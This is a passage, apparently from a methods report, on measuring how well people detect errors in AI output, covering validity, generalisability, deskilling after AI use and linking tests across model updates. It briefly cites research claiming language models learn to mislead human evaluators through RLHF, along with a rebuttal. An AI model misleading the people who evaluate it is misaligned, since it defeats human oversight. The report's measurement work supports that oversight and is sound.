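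The evidence from AI literacy shows how much format matters. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with twelve knowledge questions from two other tests, but at 0.04 with a scale of self-rated AI skills. The 0.58 is somewhat inflated, because those two tests also supplied questions to the AICOS, and its makers picked the twelve so that other questions covered the same content. Zhang and colleagues compared teachers' self-ratings and test scores on similar areas of AI literacy. The highest of their twelve correlations was 0.24, and correcting it for measurement error would raise it only to about a third. They also sorted the teachers into profiles. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored comparatively low, and another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near average.

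The scale by Lau and colleagues correlated at 0.70 with a questionnaire on general critical thinking, but at only about 0.25 with accuracy in the fact-checking task. Its retest correlations were 0.70 after one week (92 people) and 0.65 after two (122 people), so people described themselves fairly consistently. Lau and colleagues also predicted that high scorers would do better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Among 376 people they did not, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute this to the puzzles, which many people have seen before and which depend partly on numerical skill. That explanation is plausible, and they went on to build a task closer to what the scale is meant to measure. The failed prediction is still some evidence against the scale, because testers who always blame the other measure can never find out that their own test is wrong.

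People's descriptions of their own habits may even conflict with their performance. More frequent AI users scored higher on the critical thinking scale, with a correlation of 0.26. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch (2026) had engineering students accept or reject GPT-5.1's solutions to physics problems, some correct and some wrong. Students who used AI more often were less accurate. The two results come from different people and tasks, and weaker students may use AI more because they need more help. Still, an employer who chose reviewers by their self-reported habits could favour heavy users who detect fewer errors.

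A knowledge test can easily achieve a low correlation with self-ratings, which Markus and colleagues count as evidence that the AICOS is distinct. This result does not separate AI literacy from general education. People with a degree averaged 31.0 out of 51 on the AICOS, and people without one averaged 26.9. Those with a degree may have learned more about AI, or they may be better at multiple-choice tests on any technical subject.

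### Subject knowledge, reading and reasoning

The most serious rival explanation for an error-detection score is that it reflects abilities psychologists and teachers have long measured, such as reading comprehension. To notice that a contract summary misstates a notice period, a reviewer has to understand the clause, hold it in mind and compare it with the summary. Someone who does this well may just be a good reader. In exploratory analyses, Flores Cruz found that reading comprehension and working memory both predicted how well people detected inconsistencies.

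In the same dissertation, Flores Cruz attributed passages to an AI, to a human or to nobody, and found that the label had no significant effect on hits, sensitivity or bias. This fits the idea that people check AI text with the same skills they use for any other text, though it does not prove that the label has no effect. A tester could go further by also having people look for errors in human-written documents. If scores on the two kinds of text correlated almost perfectly after correction for measurement error, an ordinary proofreading test would be enough.

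Strong academic performance also predicted success at identifying a false AI answer in a study of 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school. Dang and Nguyen, in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, found that only 20 per cent of the students did so in an assessment that counted towards their marks. Interpretive skill, good writing and scepticism about AI also predicted success, while the ability to apply memorised knowledge was less useful. Dang and Nguyen explain in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* that the task was a single question in an econometrics assignment, with answers from ChatGPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old.

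A single question cannot show how good these students are at detecting errors. The 20 per cent detection rate is fairly precise for this error and students like these (95 per cent interval about 15 to 26 per cent), but nearly all of them might have noticed a more obvious error. With one result per student, we cannot estimate reliability or separate ability from the difficulty of the item. We also cannot calculate a person's d', so a student who understood the mistake looks the same as one who distrusts everything an AI writes. Since scepticism was among the predictors, some of the successful students may have been distrustful without understanding the mistake. A pass-or-fail result that only 20 per cent achieve also limits the correlations a study can find. Even a perfect predictor, if normally distributed, could correlate with it at no more than 0.70.

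The direct way to test the rival explanation is to measure subject knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning separately, and then see whether the error-detection score still helps to predict the errors people catch at work. The tester fits a regression such as

W = b₀ + b₁D + b₂K + b₃R + b₄G + error

where W is detection at work, D the error-detection score, K subject knowledge, R reading comprehension and G general reasoning. The rival explanation predicts that b₁ will be zero once the other measures are in the equation.

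W is the hardest part to obtain, because work records leave out the errors that nobody found. The employer can slip known errors into the normal flow of documents, with the reviewers' general consent, and remove any that remain before the documents go out. The employer should also count needless flags. Each reviewer has to see enough of the known errors for their catch rate to be measured reliably. Suppose reviewers' true catch rates average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points. The observed catch rates then have a reliability of only about 0.5 with ten errors per reviewer, and about 0.75 with thirty.

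Everyone who takes the test should go on to do the work, whatever their score. If the employer hires only the top half, a correlation of 0.40 among all applicants falls to about 0.25 among those hired, which can make the test look much less useful than it is.

To see how the regression works, suppose that reading comprehension is the only rival. The error-detection score and the reading score each correlate at 0.40 with detection at work, and at 0.60 with each other. With all the measures standardised, the weight on the error-detection score is

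b₁ = (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.25

The reading score alone explains 16 per cent of the variation in detection at work, and adding the new test raises this to 20 per cent. A study would need about 160 reviewers to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a gain of that size at the usual significance level.

Even a significant gain can mislead if the reading test is imprecise. Controlling for an unreliable reading score removes only part of the influence of reading, and the rest is wrongly attributed to the error-detection score. In this example, if the reading test has a reliability of 0.6, correcting for its measurement error lowers b₁ to exactly zero. The correlations are then what we would expect if both tests were mediocre measures of reading. If the reliability is 0.9, the correction lowers b₁ only to 0.22, so the new test still adds something. A short, crude measure of a rival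 ability therefore makes it easy for an error-detection test to appear to add something. The tester should use good measures of the rival abilities, preferably two of each, and a model that accounts for their measurement error.

No study has yet made this comparison for an error-detection test. The closest in form is a study by the GLAT's developers, in which 83 students with healthcare backgrounds interpreted charts, first alone and then with a chatbot. After controlling for the students' first score and their general skill at reading charts, GLAT scores still predicted performance with the chatbot, with a standardised weight of 0.22 (p = 0.04), while self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not. Chart-reading skill, the subject knowledge in this task, had a larger weight of 0.32. The study did not include measures of general reasoning or text comprehension. It also provides little evidence about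 catching errors, because the researchers had built the chatbot to look up relevant information so that it would make fewer mistakes.

The meaning of a failure depends on how the tester defines the construct. If reading comprehension explained the whole relation between scores and work, the employer could replace the new test with a reading test. If subject knowledge explained it, a tester who counts that knowledge as part of the construct might still be satisfied, though an existing exam might work just as well. A tester who excludes subject knowledge, as Peh and colleagues do, would have to withdraw the claim.

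The tester can supplement the regression with an experiment, giving half of the reviewers a sheet with every fact they need and the other half nothing. If specialists' advantage disappears among reviewers with the sheet, the original items were measuring what people knew. If the advantage remains, specialists may also be better at checking, or they may just find the material easier to read.

### Consequences

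Evidence on consequences concerns what happens when an organisation acts on the scores. An employer could introduce the test in some teams, chosen at random, and compare how many errors those teams and the other teams let through. The test has not helped if the teams using it let through as many errors as the others, or let through fewer only because their reviewers flag far more correct work. They could even let through more, for example if managers drop a second check because the first reviewer passed the test.

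The scores may also be unfair to some groups. Men averaged 29.7 on the AICOS and women 28.1, and Markus and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a real difference in ability. To support that, they would need to show that men and women of equal ability are equally likely to answer each question correctly. A question that fails this condition shows differential item functioning. Lau and colleagues checked their scale for this and found that it worked in much the same way for both sexes.

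For error detection, language is probably the more pressing case. If second-language readers score lower on the test but catch more errors at work than native speakers with the same score, the test underestimates them, perhaps because it has a time limit that the job does not. Messick held that unequal results count against a test's validity when they come from something the test wrongly includes or leaves out. If the lower-scoring group does miss more errors at work, the unequal results may still be unwelcome, but they don't make the test less valid.

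Dang and Nguyen report that structured feedback reduced the initial differences between students in detecting false answers. An employer who uses a test only to reject people could therefore turn away reviewers who would have met the standard after some training. To check this, the employer could train a random half of the low scorers, have all of them review documents under supervision, and compare the errors the two groups catch.

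## Whether the ability carries over between tasks and lasts over time

An employer who gives a reviewer a year's contracts because of one good test score assumes that she would have done about as well on other drafts and will still do so months later. Testers can check both assumptions by having the same people review different material at different times.

### Splitting scores into their sources

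Suppose Amara scores 8 for checking a contract and 4 for checking a customer email, while Joel scores 5 and 7. Both average 6, so they show no difference in overall skill on these two tasks, but Amara did much better on the contract and Joel on the email. Psychometricians call this pattern a person-by-task interaction.

Classical test theory puts the interaction into a single error term with everything else that disturbs a score. Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and others set out in 1972, estimates each source of error separately. For tests taken with a live AI, Peh and colleagues distinguish four sources of variation in how people rank:

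- *Person*: some people do better than others on average over all tasks of the kind.
- *Person by task*: some people do better on particular tasks than their average would suggest.
- *The AI's randomness*: the same request can produce a good draft for one person and a poor one for another.
- *Marking error*: another marker might have given the same answer a different mark.

Writing these variances as σ²ₚ, σ²ₚₜ, σ²ₐ and σ²ₘ, the generalisability coefficient for a test with T tasks and M markers per answer is

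Eρ² = σ²ₚ / [σ²ₚ + (σ²ₚₜ + σ²ₐ + σ²ₘ/M) / T]

Like reliability, the generalizability coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It leaves out task difficulty, because a hard task lowers everyone's score without changing their ranking. Difficulty does matter when people take different tasks or have to reach a fixed mark.

In an invented example, the four variances are 0.30, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.40, and one marker scores each answer. A single task gives a coefficient of 0.30/1.50 = 0.20. Ten tasks give 0.30 / (0.30 + 1.20/10) = 0.71, and sixteen give 0.80. With two markers, fourteen tasks are enough to reach 0.80, but the markers must give 28 marks instead of 16.

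The AI's randomness is hard to estimate from candidates' results because each person gets only one draft per task. Peh and colleagues propose estimating it from the repeated runs that testers make before using an item. Those runs show how much the result varies when nobody improves the AI's work, but a careful reviewer might reduce some of that variation. A test of error detection can avoid most of the problem by giving everyone the same stored drafts, so that nobody gets an easier draft by luck. Some drafts will still suit some people better than others, and this becomes part of the person-by-task variance.

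### How much depends on the task

The person-by-task share is often large. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed practical tests from schools and the American military. Pupils worked out which paper towel absorbed the most water, for example, and marines gave CPR and measured distances on a map.

| Test | People | Person-by-task share of variance | Tasks needed for a coefficient of about 0.80 |
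|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 15 |
| California science assessment | 120 | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 35 |

Trained markers agreed so closely in these studies that marking error was negligible. If marking error were also negligible in the invented case, eleven tasks would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80. The person-by-task variance would remain, and only more tasks would reduce its effect.

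A large person-by-task share limits what a tester can claim about a general ability. In the invented case, even if the tester removed all noise from the AI and the marking, people's performance on any two tasks would correlate at only 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. The sixteen-task test ranks people well on their average over many tasks, but its scores would correlate at only about 0.52 with the same people's performance on one further task, even if that performance were measured perfectly. An average over many loosely related skills can be reliable, so a coefficient of 0.80 does not show that the test measures one general ability.

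People's performance may also vary from day to day. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do the same two science tasks in May and again in October. Stable differences between pupils across tasks and occasions made up only 4 per cent of the variance, and stable strengths on one task or the other made up 32 per cent. The largest part, 59 per cent, came from pupils who did better on one task in May and on the other in October. The sample was small, and most of these pupils scored near the top, which made stable differences between them hard to detect.

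Most studies test people only once, so they cannot separate stable strengths from changes in their performance from one day to the next. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) re-examined the earlier school data and concluded that both contributed to the variation in scores. If reviewers have stable strengths, such as being good with figures, the tester can sort the tasks by type and include some of each. If their performance shifts unpredictably, sorting will not help, and the tester needs more tasks, preferably on several days.

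### Three views of what lies behind the scores

Differences in how well people detect errors could have three explanations. People may have one general ability that they use on any AI output. They may have separate abilities in separate fields, so that a lawyer who catches invented cases has no advantage in finding errors in code. Or they may have no lasting ability, and how well they check may depend on their workload, how tired they are and how often the AI has been wrong lately.

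For each view, the table shows what the correlation between scores on two single tasks would be if that view were entirely correct. It uses the invented case, where noise from the AI and the marking makes up 0.60 of the total variance of 1.50, so no correlation can exceed 0.90/1.50 = 0.60.

| View | Different fields, same sitting | Same field, another day in different circumstances | Different fields, another day in different circumstances |
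|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Separate abilities by field | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A response to the situation | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that people's circumstances differ on the day of the test. Someone who has slept badly will do worse on every task in that sitting, which looks the same as low general ability. Someone who tests people only once therefore cannot tell the first view from the third. The truth is probably a mixture, and the sizes of the correlations would show how much each part contributes.

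A direct study would have the same reviewers check drafts from more than one AI system, in several fields and on at least two days. It would need several drafts in each field so that researchers could estimate how reliable each score is and correct the correlations for measurement error. It should also give reviewers the facts needed for each task, because otherwise what look like separate abilities might just be separate bodies of knowledge.

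Existing evidence is less direct. The general collaborative ability that Riedl and Weidmann report fits the first view, but each person in their data used only one AI model. In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting differences in how people work with AI, without specifying them in advance. One AI model read transcripts and listed what each user did, and the researchers grouped similar behaviours into traits. A second model rated every session on each trait from 1 to 5. The researchers then selected ten traits that varied widely between users and overlapped little with each other.

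They applied the method to 1,540 sessions in which 171 students used an AI tutor, over two semesters of the same university course. In the first semester, earlier grades explained 34 per cent of the variation in exam results, and the traits explained a further 14 percentage points. In the second, the traits added 5.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.14). With about 170 exam results per semester on average, ten meaningless variables would add roughly 5 points on average.

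Ikram and colleagues then used the formula from each semester to predict results in the other, with two sets of traits. Three of the four comparisons gave worse predictions than earlier exam results alone, and the fourth gave slightly better ones. The researchers conclude that the traits are not skills, because skills should carry over to new settings and improve with practice, and most of the traits showed no clear improvement over time.

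This result is a reason not to judge people by how they use an AI, but it does not rule out a stable ability. A student could keep the same habits all year while those habits help with one exam and not with another. The average score on a trait can also stay level while individuals' rankings change. The ratings were also noisy, which would weaken any prediction. Two human raters agreed only moderately with each other (weighted kappa 0.45) and less with the AI's ratings (0.23 and 0.34). Among professional developers, traits did help to predict how well coding sessions went for people whose data the researchers had held back, but they raised the explained variation only from 6.3 to 9.7 per cent.

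### Why a strong effect can give a poor ranking

Researchers often measure individuals with tasks that have worked well in experiments. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains why such tasks can be poor measures of individual differences. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names another colour. Nearly everyone shows the effect, and one large project reproduced it in every attempt. But if nearly everyone slows down by about the same amount, the task cannot show who is better at it.

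Differences between people raise retest reliability, which helps in ranking them, because measurement error then makes up a smaller share of the variation in scores. But these differences hurt an experiment that compares the same people under two conditions, because variation in how strongly they respond adds to the uncertainty about the average effect.

Suppose a prompt to "check every source" raises the share of errors that people catch by 20 points on average, and the measurement error in each person's gain has a standard deviation of 6 points. If people's true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, an experiment with 50 people gives a t statistic of about 21, which is very strong evidence of an average effect. But the reliability of the individual gains is 9 / (9 + 36), or 0.20. If true gains instead have a standard deviation of 12 points, the t statistic falls to about 10.5 and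 the reliability rises to 0.80, so the evidence of an average effect is weaker even though the experiment measures differences between individuals more reliably.

In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge and colleagues tested groups of 42 to 62 students twice on seven classic tasks, usually three weeks apart. Retest reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82 and were low for most tasks, mainly because the students differed little from one another, not because the measurements were unusually noisy.

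Measures of how far an AI misleads someone can also be unreliable because they often subtract one score from another, such as a person's accuracy with bad advice from their accuracy working alone. If the two scores have equal variances, the same reliability ρ and a correlation of r, the reliability of their difference is (ρ − r) / (1 − r). For example, two scores with reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 give a difference with a reliability of only 0.5.

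Low reliability can also make one ability look like several. If two tests of error detection each have a reliability of 0.3, their scores will correlate at only 0.3 even when both measure the same ability. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.2 between catching errors in contracts and catching them in code therefore needs to know both reliabilities before concluding that the skills are separate.

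Work records can provide retest data over longer periods. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors who examined patients' bowels for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors worked without AI, then with a system that marks possible polyps on the screen, then without it again. The paper gives the share of examinations in which each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. These shares correlate at 0.78 across the 13 doctors between the two periods without AI, although the periods were on average about ten months apart for the experienced doctors and seventeen for the others.

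That is encouraging, but with 13 people the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.93. Doctors may also keep seeing different kinds of patients, which would make their rates look stable whatever their skill. However, three of the doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period, so chance had a large effect on their rates and would tend to make them look less stable. Finding polyps is only one task in one field, so a high retest correlation could reflect either a general ability or one specific to that task.

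### Whether using AI wears the ability away

People's ranking can stay stable while everyone's performance declines. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported such a decline at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. They studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

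The study is relevant because it measured how well doctors detected growths without AI after they had started using it regularly for that task, although it did not test whether they could detect mistakes in AI output.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study's design cannot show that AI caused it. After AI was introduced, a computer switched it on or off according to the date, so days with AI could be compared with days without it, but every doctor worked on both kinds of day. Testing the effect of exposure to AI would require comparison with similar doctors who never started using it, and the study included none.

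Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced. But they did not know the reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from 2026, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

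Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be closer to average next time. Testers see the same effect when they retest only their best reviewers. If a test has a reliability of 0.7, people who scored one standard deviation above average will score, on average, only 0.7 standard deviations above it on the retest, even if their skill hasn't changed.

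Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but used it less. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a response to the situation might disappear once the AI was gone.

Pedersen and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the difference almost vanished once the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the examinations. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the loss may be temporary.

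But the Norwegian study does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their progress could have hidden a loss.

An employer could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing half of its reviewers to use AI for everything while the rest do part of their work unaided. It would then test everyone without AI, once immediately and again after a few weeks of unaided work. If the reviewers who had used AI for everything did worse on the first test, random assignment would make that good evidence that AI use had weakened their unaided checking. If they still did worse on the second test, they had probably lost skill, but if they had caught up, they had either only been paying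 less attention or had relearned quickly.

### Estimating how fast the ability fades

A safety team that keeps human reviewers in case its automated checker fails needs to know how long their ability will last. Gan and Gan propose estimating this from repeated tests without the checker. They measure capability, y, as the square of d' minus the squared d' of people without the special training. They square d' because, in their model, independent sources of evidence add up in those units. Capability then changes from one period to the next according to

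yₜ₊₁ = q·yₜ + uₜ

where q is the share that survives and u is what practice and training add. The tester regresses each new score on the previous score and on records of practice and training, and the coefficient on the previous score estimates q. If the tests are k periods apart, the coefficient estimates q to the power k.

The tester needs records of what people did. Gan and Gan describe how the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, but its auditor later found that the regulator could not easily determine how often pilots did so. Practice seems to matter a good deal. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did.

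A decline over one period is hard to detect in one person. In Gan and Gan's simulation, reviewers catch half of all errors and wrongly flag 5 per cent of correct work, which gives a squared d' of 2.71 and a capability of 2.46 above the baseline. If 15 per cent of that capability fades in one period, squared d' falls by 0.37. A test with 100 wrong items and 100 clean ones measures squared d' with a standard error of about 0.8. An employer would have to test about 75 reviewers twice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average loss. After five periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.37, and about six reviewers might be enough. Both figures leave out day-to-day variation in performance, so the real numbers would be higher.

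Noise in the scores also biases the estimate of q. Some people's previous scores were high partly through luck that will not carry over to the next test, so the link between the two scores is weaker than the link between the underlying capabilities. In the simplest case, with no practice or training in between, the expected regression coefficient is q times the reliability of the previous score. If q is 0.85 and the reliability is 0.6, the expected coefficient is 0.51, and reviewers seem to lose almost half of their capability each period when they really lose 15 per cent. If more capable reviewers also practise more, some of the effect of their earlier capability is wrongly attributed to practice.

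Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test into two halves with different items and scoring them separately. The tester divides the covariance between the next score and one half by the covariance between the two halves. Luck on individual items differs between the halves, so it cancels out of both covariances on average. If true capability has a variance of 1, the first covariance is 0.85 and the second is 1, so their ratio recovers q.

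This works only if the measurement errors in the two halves are independent. A tired reviewer, for example, will do worse on both. If such day-to-day effects have a variance of 0.25, the covariance between the halves rises to 1.25 and the estimate falls to 0.68. Giving the two halves on different days would help, and the large changes in pupils between May and October suggest that this may be worth the extra effort.

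The size of the bias affects how much reserve capability a team plans for. Suppose the checker fails and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The team must make four rounds of decisions with the capability it already has, and only q³ of that is left by the last round. If q is 0.85, the reviewers need to start with 1.63 times the capability required. A team that used the biased estimate of 0.51 would calculate that they needed 7.5 times the capability required, and might wrongly conclude that human reviewers could not provide the backup at all.

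## Keeping scores comparable when the AI system changes

Tracking reviewers' ability over time requires repeated tests, and the AI system often changes between tests. Suppose a firm tests 100 reviewers in the spring on drafts from the model it uses. The supplier updates the model over the summer, and in the autumn the firm tests 100 reviewers, some of them new, on drafts from the updated version. A typical reviewer judges 60 per cent of items correctly in the spring and 67 per cent in the autumn.

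In the one-parameter model, a rise from 60 to 67 per cent means the gap between ability and difficulty has widened by 0.3 units. The reviewers may have become 0.3 units more able, or the new errors may be 0.3 units easier to see. The errors may also be one unit easier and the reviewers 0.7 units less able. If the two tests have no items in common, the scores fit all these explanations equally well.

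Research on telling AI-generated images from real ones, a different skill from error detection, has the same ambiguity. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, report that 1,664 people judged 85 per cent of portraits correctly. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports 54 per cent for 165 people. Pavão chose difficult images, so we can't tell from these scores which group was better at the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI-generated content has become harder to tell from real content since January 2025. People may have been learning what it looks like over the same period. Kim and Kim raise that possibility but point out that they collected their data only once, so they cannot tell whether anyone improved.

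### Newer output is not always harder to judge

Showing old and new material to the same people in one sitting removes the ambiguity, because their ability hardly changes within a few minutes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) did this with fake videos of people speaking. In each of 232 sessions, a volunteer judged 30 silent five-second clips, ten from each of three datasets. Half of the clips were fake. One dataset held clips from seven recent video generators, and the other two used techniques such as face-swapping and lip-syncing.

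Viewers caught 52.6 per cent of the fakes from the recent generators, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in the other two datasets. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three (76.0, 75.5 and 72.8 per cent). These pooled rates imply a d' of 0.77 for the recent generators and 1.35 and 1.13 for the others, so the recent fakes were harder to tell from real clips.

Detection rates for the recent generators varied widely around the average, however. Viewers caught 76.5 per cent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2 per cent of those LTX 2.3 produced from a real opening frame. They also called 24.0 per cent of real clips fake, so they could not tell these LTX clips from real footage. Some face-swapping methods in the comparison datasets were also hard to detect, with viewers catching 41.7 per cent of the fakes from one and 43.5 per cent from another.

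In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a generator's age was an even poorer guide to how hard its fakes were to detect. The researchers averaged viewers' ratings of each video and used the average to determine whether viewers had collectively identified a fake. By this measure, viewers identified 96 per cent of the fakes from a method published in 2024 but only 59 per cent of those from a 2021 method.

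The generation technique does not reliably predict difficulty either. For the three open models in DF26, viewers caught 35 per cent of clips generated from a real opening frame and 47 per cent of those generated from text alone. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports the opposite order, with 79 per cent for clips generated from an image and 43 per cent for those generated from text. Testers also can't estimate difficulty by giving the items to an AI, since the LTX clips that fooled people were among the easier ones for automated detectors.

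It is also unclear whether updates make errors in text harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after further training on human feedback. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported major bugs in the training set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. For now, a tester has to try each new set of errors on people to measure how hard the errors are to detect.

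### Frozen and live AI output

A tester can show everybody the same stored set of AI drafts, or have the current model write a new draft for each candidate. Stored drafts, often called frozen drafts, keep scores comparable across candidates and years. But after two or three updates, they contain the errors of a system that nobody uses anymore, and candidates have had more time to pass on the answers.

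Live drafts show how the current system behaves, but the same request can produce different text each time, so each candidate gets a different draft. Someone then has to find the errors in every draft before marking can begin. A live draft also cannot be used to link scores from two versions of a test, because only one candidate has judged it.

Peh and colleagues combine the two in their checking tasks. A fixed version of the model writes the draft, and a program then inserts known errors. They had first tried instructing the model to state a falsehood, but it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed that an error had been requested. The inserted errors are unsupported claims and omissions of relevant content, both of which published studies have found to be common in machine-written summaries. The marker therefore has a known error to score against in current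 prose. However, those studies examined earlier systems, and the rest of the draft may contain errors that the model made itself.

Scores would be more comparable if the test used three kinds of material. Perhaps 20 items would be the same in every version of the test. Another 40 would be recent drafts from the current model, stored so that everyone tested that season sees the same ones. A short live exercise, scored separately, would test whether people who do well on stored drafts also do well with the live system. The share of wrong items should stay the same in each version, because changing it can change which of two people has the higher accuracy.

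Candidates have to judge the frozen items without AI help, because a better assistant raises their chance of passing an unchanged item. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) shows how quickly that chance can rise.

### Linking two versions through anchor items

Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a change of test form and propose linking the two forms through anchor items, which are identical in both. They have worked with only one model so far and have not yet tried this.

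Suppose the firm's spring and autumn tests share five frozen drafts, each with one error. The tester fits the one-parameter model separately in each season, setting zero at the average ability of that season's reviewers.

| Error in the frozen draft | Spring difficulty | Autumn difficulty | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | −1.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Misstated deadline | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
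| Contradiction between two clauses | 0.0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Claim the source does not support | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Invented citation | 0.9 | 2.4 | +1.5 |

The drafts have not changed, so if four of them look 0.3 units harder relative to the average reviewer, the most likely explanation is that the average reviewer is 0.3 units less able. The tester therefore subtracts 0.3 from every autumn ability and difficulty estimate to put them on the spring scale.

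This resolves the ambiguity in the average scores. A typical reviewer scored 60 per cent in the spring, which implies an average item difficulty of about −0.4. The autumn score of 67 per cent implies a difficulty of −0.7 on the autumn scale, or −1.0 on the spring scale. The new errors were about 0.6 units easier to see, so the firm's average rose even though its reviewers had become slightly worse.

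The invented-citation item moved five times as far as each of the other anchors. If the tester keeps it, the average movement is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.5)/5 = 0.54 instead of 0.30, and every autumn score on the spring scale falls by a further 0.24. A reviewer whose autumn estimate was 0.50 gets 0.20 without the citation item and −0.04 with it. This 0.24 difference is smaller than the usual error in one person's score, but it lowers everyone's score, so it does not average out across the firm.

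In a two-parameter model, the damage can be worse because the tester must also match the spread of the two scales. One common method multiplies autumn abilities by the standard deviation of the anchors' spring difficulties divided by that of their autumn difficulties. Including the citation item lowers this ratio from 1 to 0.67/1.05, or 0.63, and a reviewer two units above the autumn average gets 0.9 on the spring scale instead of 1.7.

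Even four anchors that agree perfectly give an imprecise link. With 100 reviewers in each season, the movement of one anchor has a standard error of about 0.32, and the average of four has one of about 0.16. The 95 per cent interval for the shift runs from roughly 0 to 0.6, so the apparent decline among the reviewers could be due to chance. Twenty anchors would reduce the standard error to about 0.07. Errors also accumulate if each version shares items only with the one before. Four links with standard errors of 0.16 give a total standard error of 0.32.

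A test of error detection needs both wrong anchors, which contain errors, and clean anchors, which don't, and the tester should link the two sets separately. Suppose news of the update makes reviewers more suspicious. They catch more errors, so the wrong anchors look 0.4 units easier, but they also flag more correct text, so the clean anchors look 0.4 units harder. A single link would average these shifts to zero and hide the change in how reviewers respond.

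### Finding out why an anchor moved

An anchor has drifted when its difficulty changes relative to the other anchors. Before dropping the invented citation, the tester should check whether chance could explain the change. With 100 reviewers in each season, the extra 1.2 units are about 2.8 standard errors, which chance is unlikely to produce even in the most extreme of five anchors. With 40 reviewers in each season, they would be about 1.7 standard errors, and the tester would have little reason to single the item out.

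The next step is to look at the item as the autumn reviewers saw it. The link to the source may have stopped working, or the item may have moved to the end of the test, where people hurry. The answer key also needs checking against current facts, because a correct statement about an interest rate or an office-holder can become false. A leaked answer is an unlikely cause, since it would have made the item easier.

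If the tester finds a fault of this kind, they should drop the item. But the reviewers may have changed instead, for example by no longer looking up citations because the updated model rarely invents them. An average autumn reviewer would then catch this error 8 per cent of the time, compared with the 23 per cent expected from the other anchors. The tester can leave the item out of the link, because it no longer reflects the general shift, but should still report the decline. Testing other frozen items with invented citations would show whether the decline extends beyond this draft.

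Statistics alone cannot identify which anchors stayed the same. If somebody had posted the answers to the other four drafts online, the reviewers might really be 1.5 units less able and those four items 1.2 units easier. Testers usually trust the majority of anchors, which assumes that most are sound. A tester should therefore set the rule for dropping anchors before seeing how it affects the scores, and publish the results with and without the dropped anchors.

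Some test items go out of date as AI systems improve. For *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) gave an AI literacy test published in 2023 to trainees in a US Navy robotics programme. Two questions were based on the assumption that humans are better than AI, one at proving mathematical theorems and the other at understanding irony. AI systems had since succeeded at both. If the answer key isn't updated, the people who know most about current AI lose marks on such questions.

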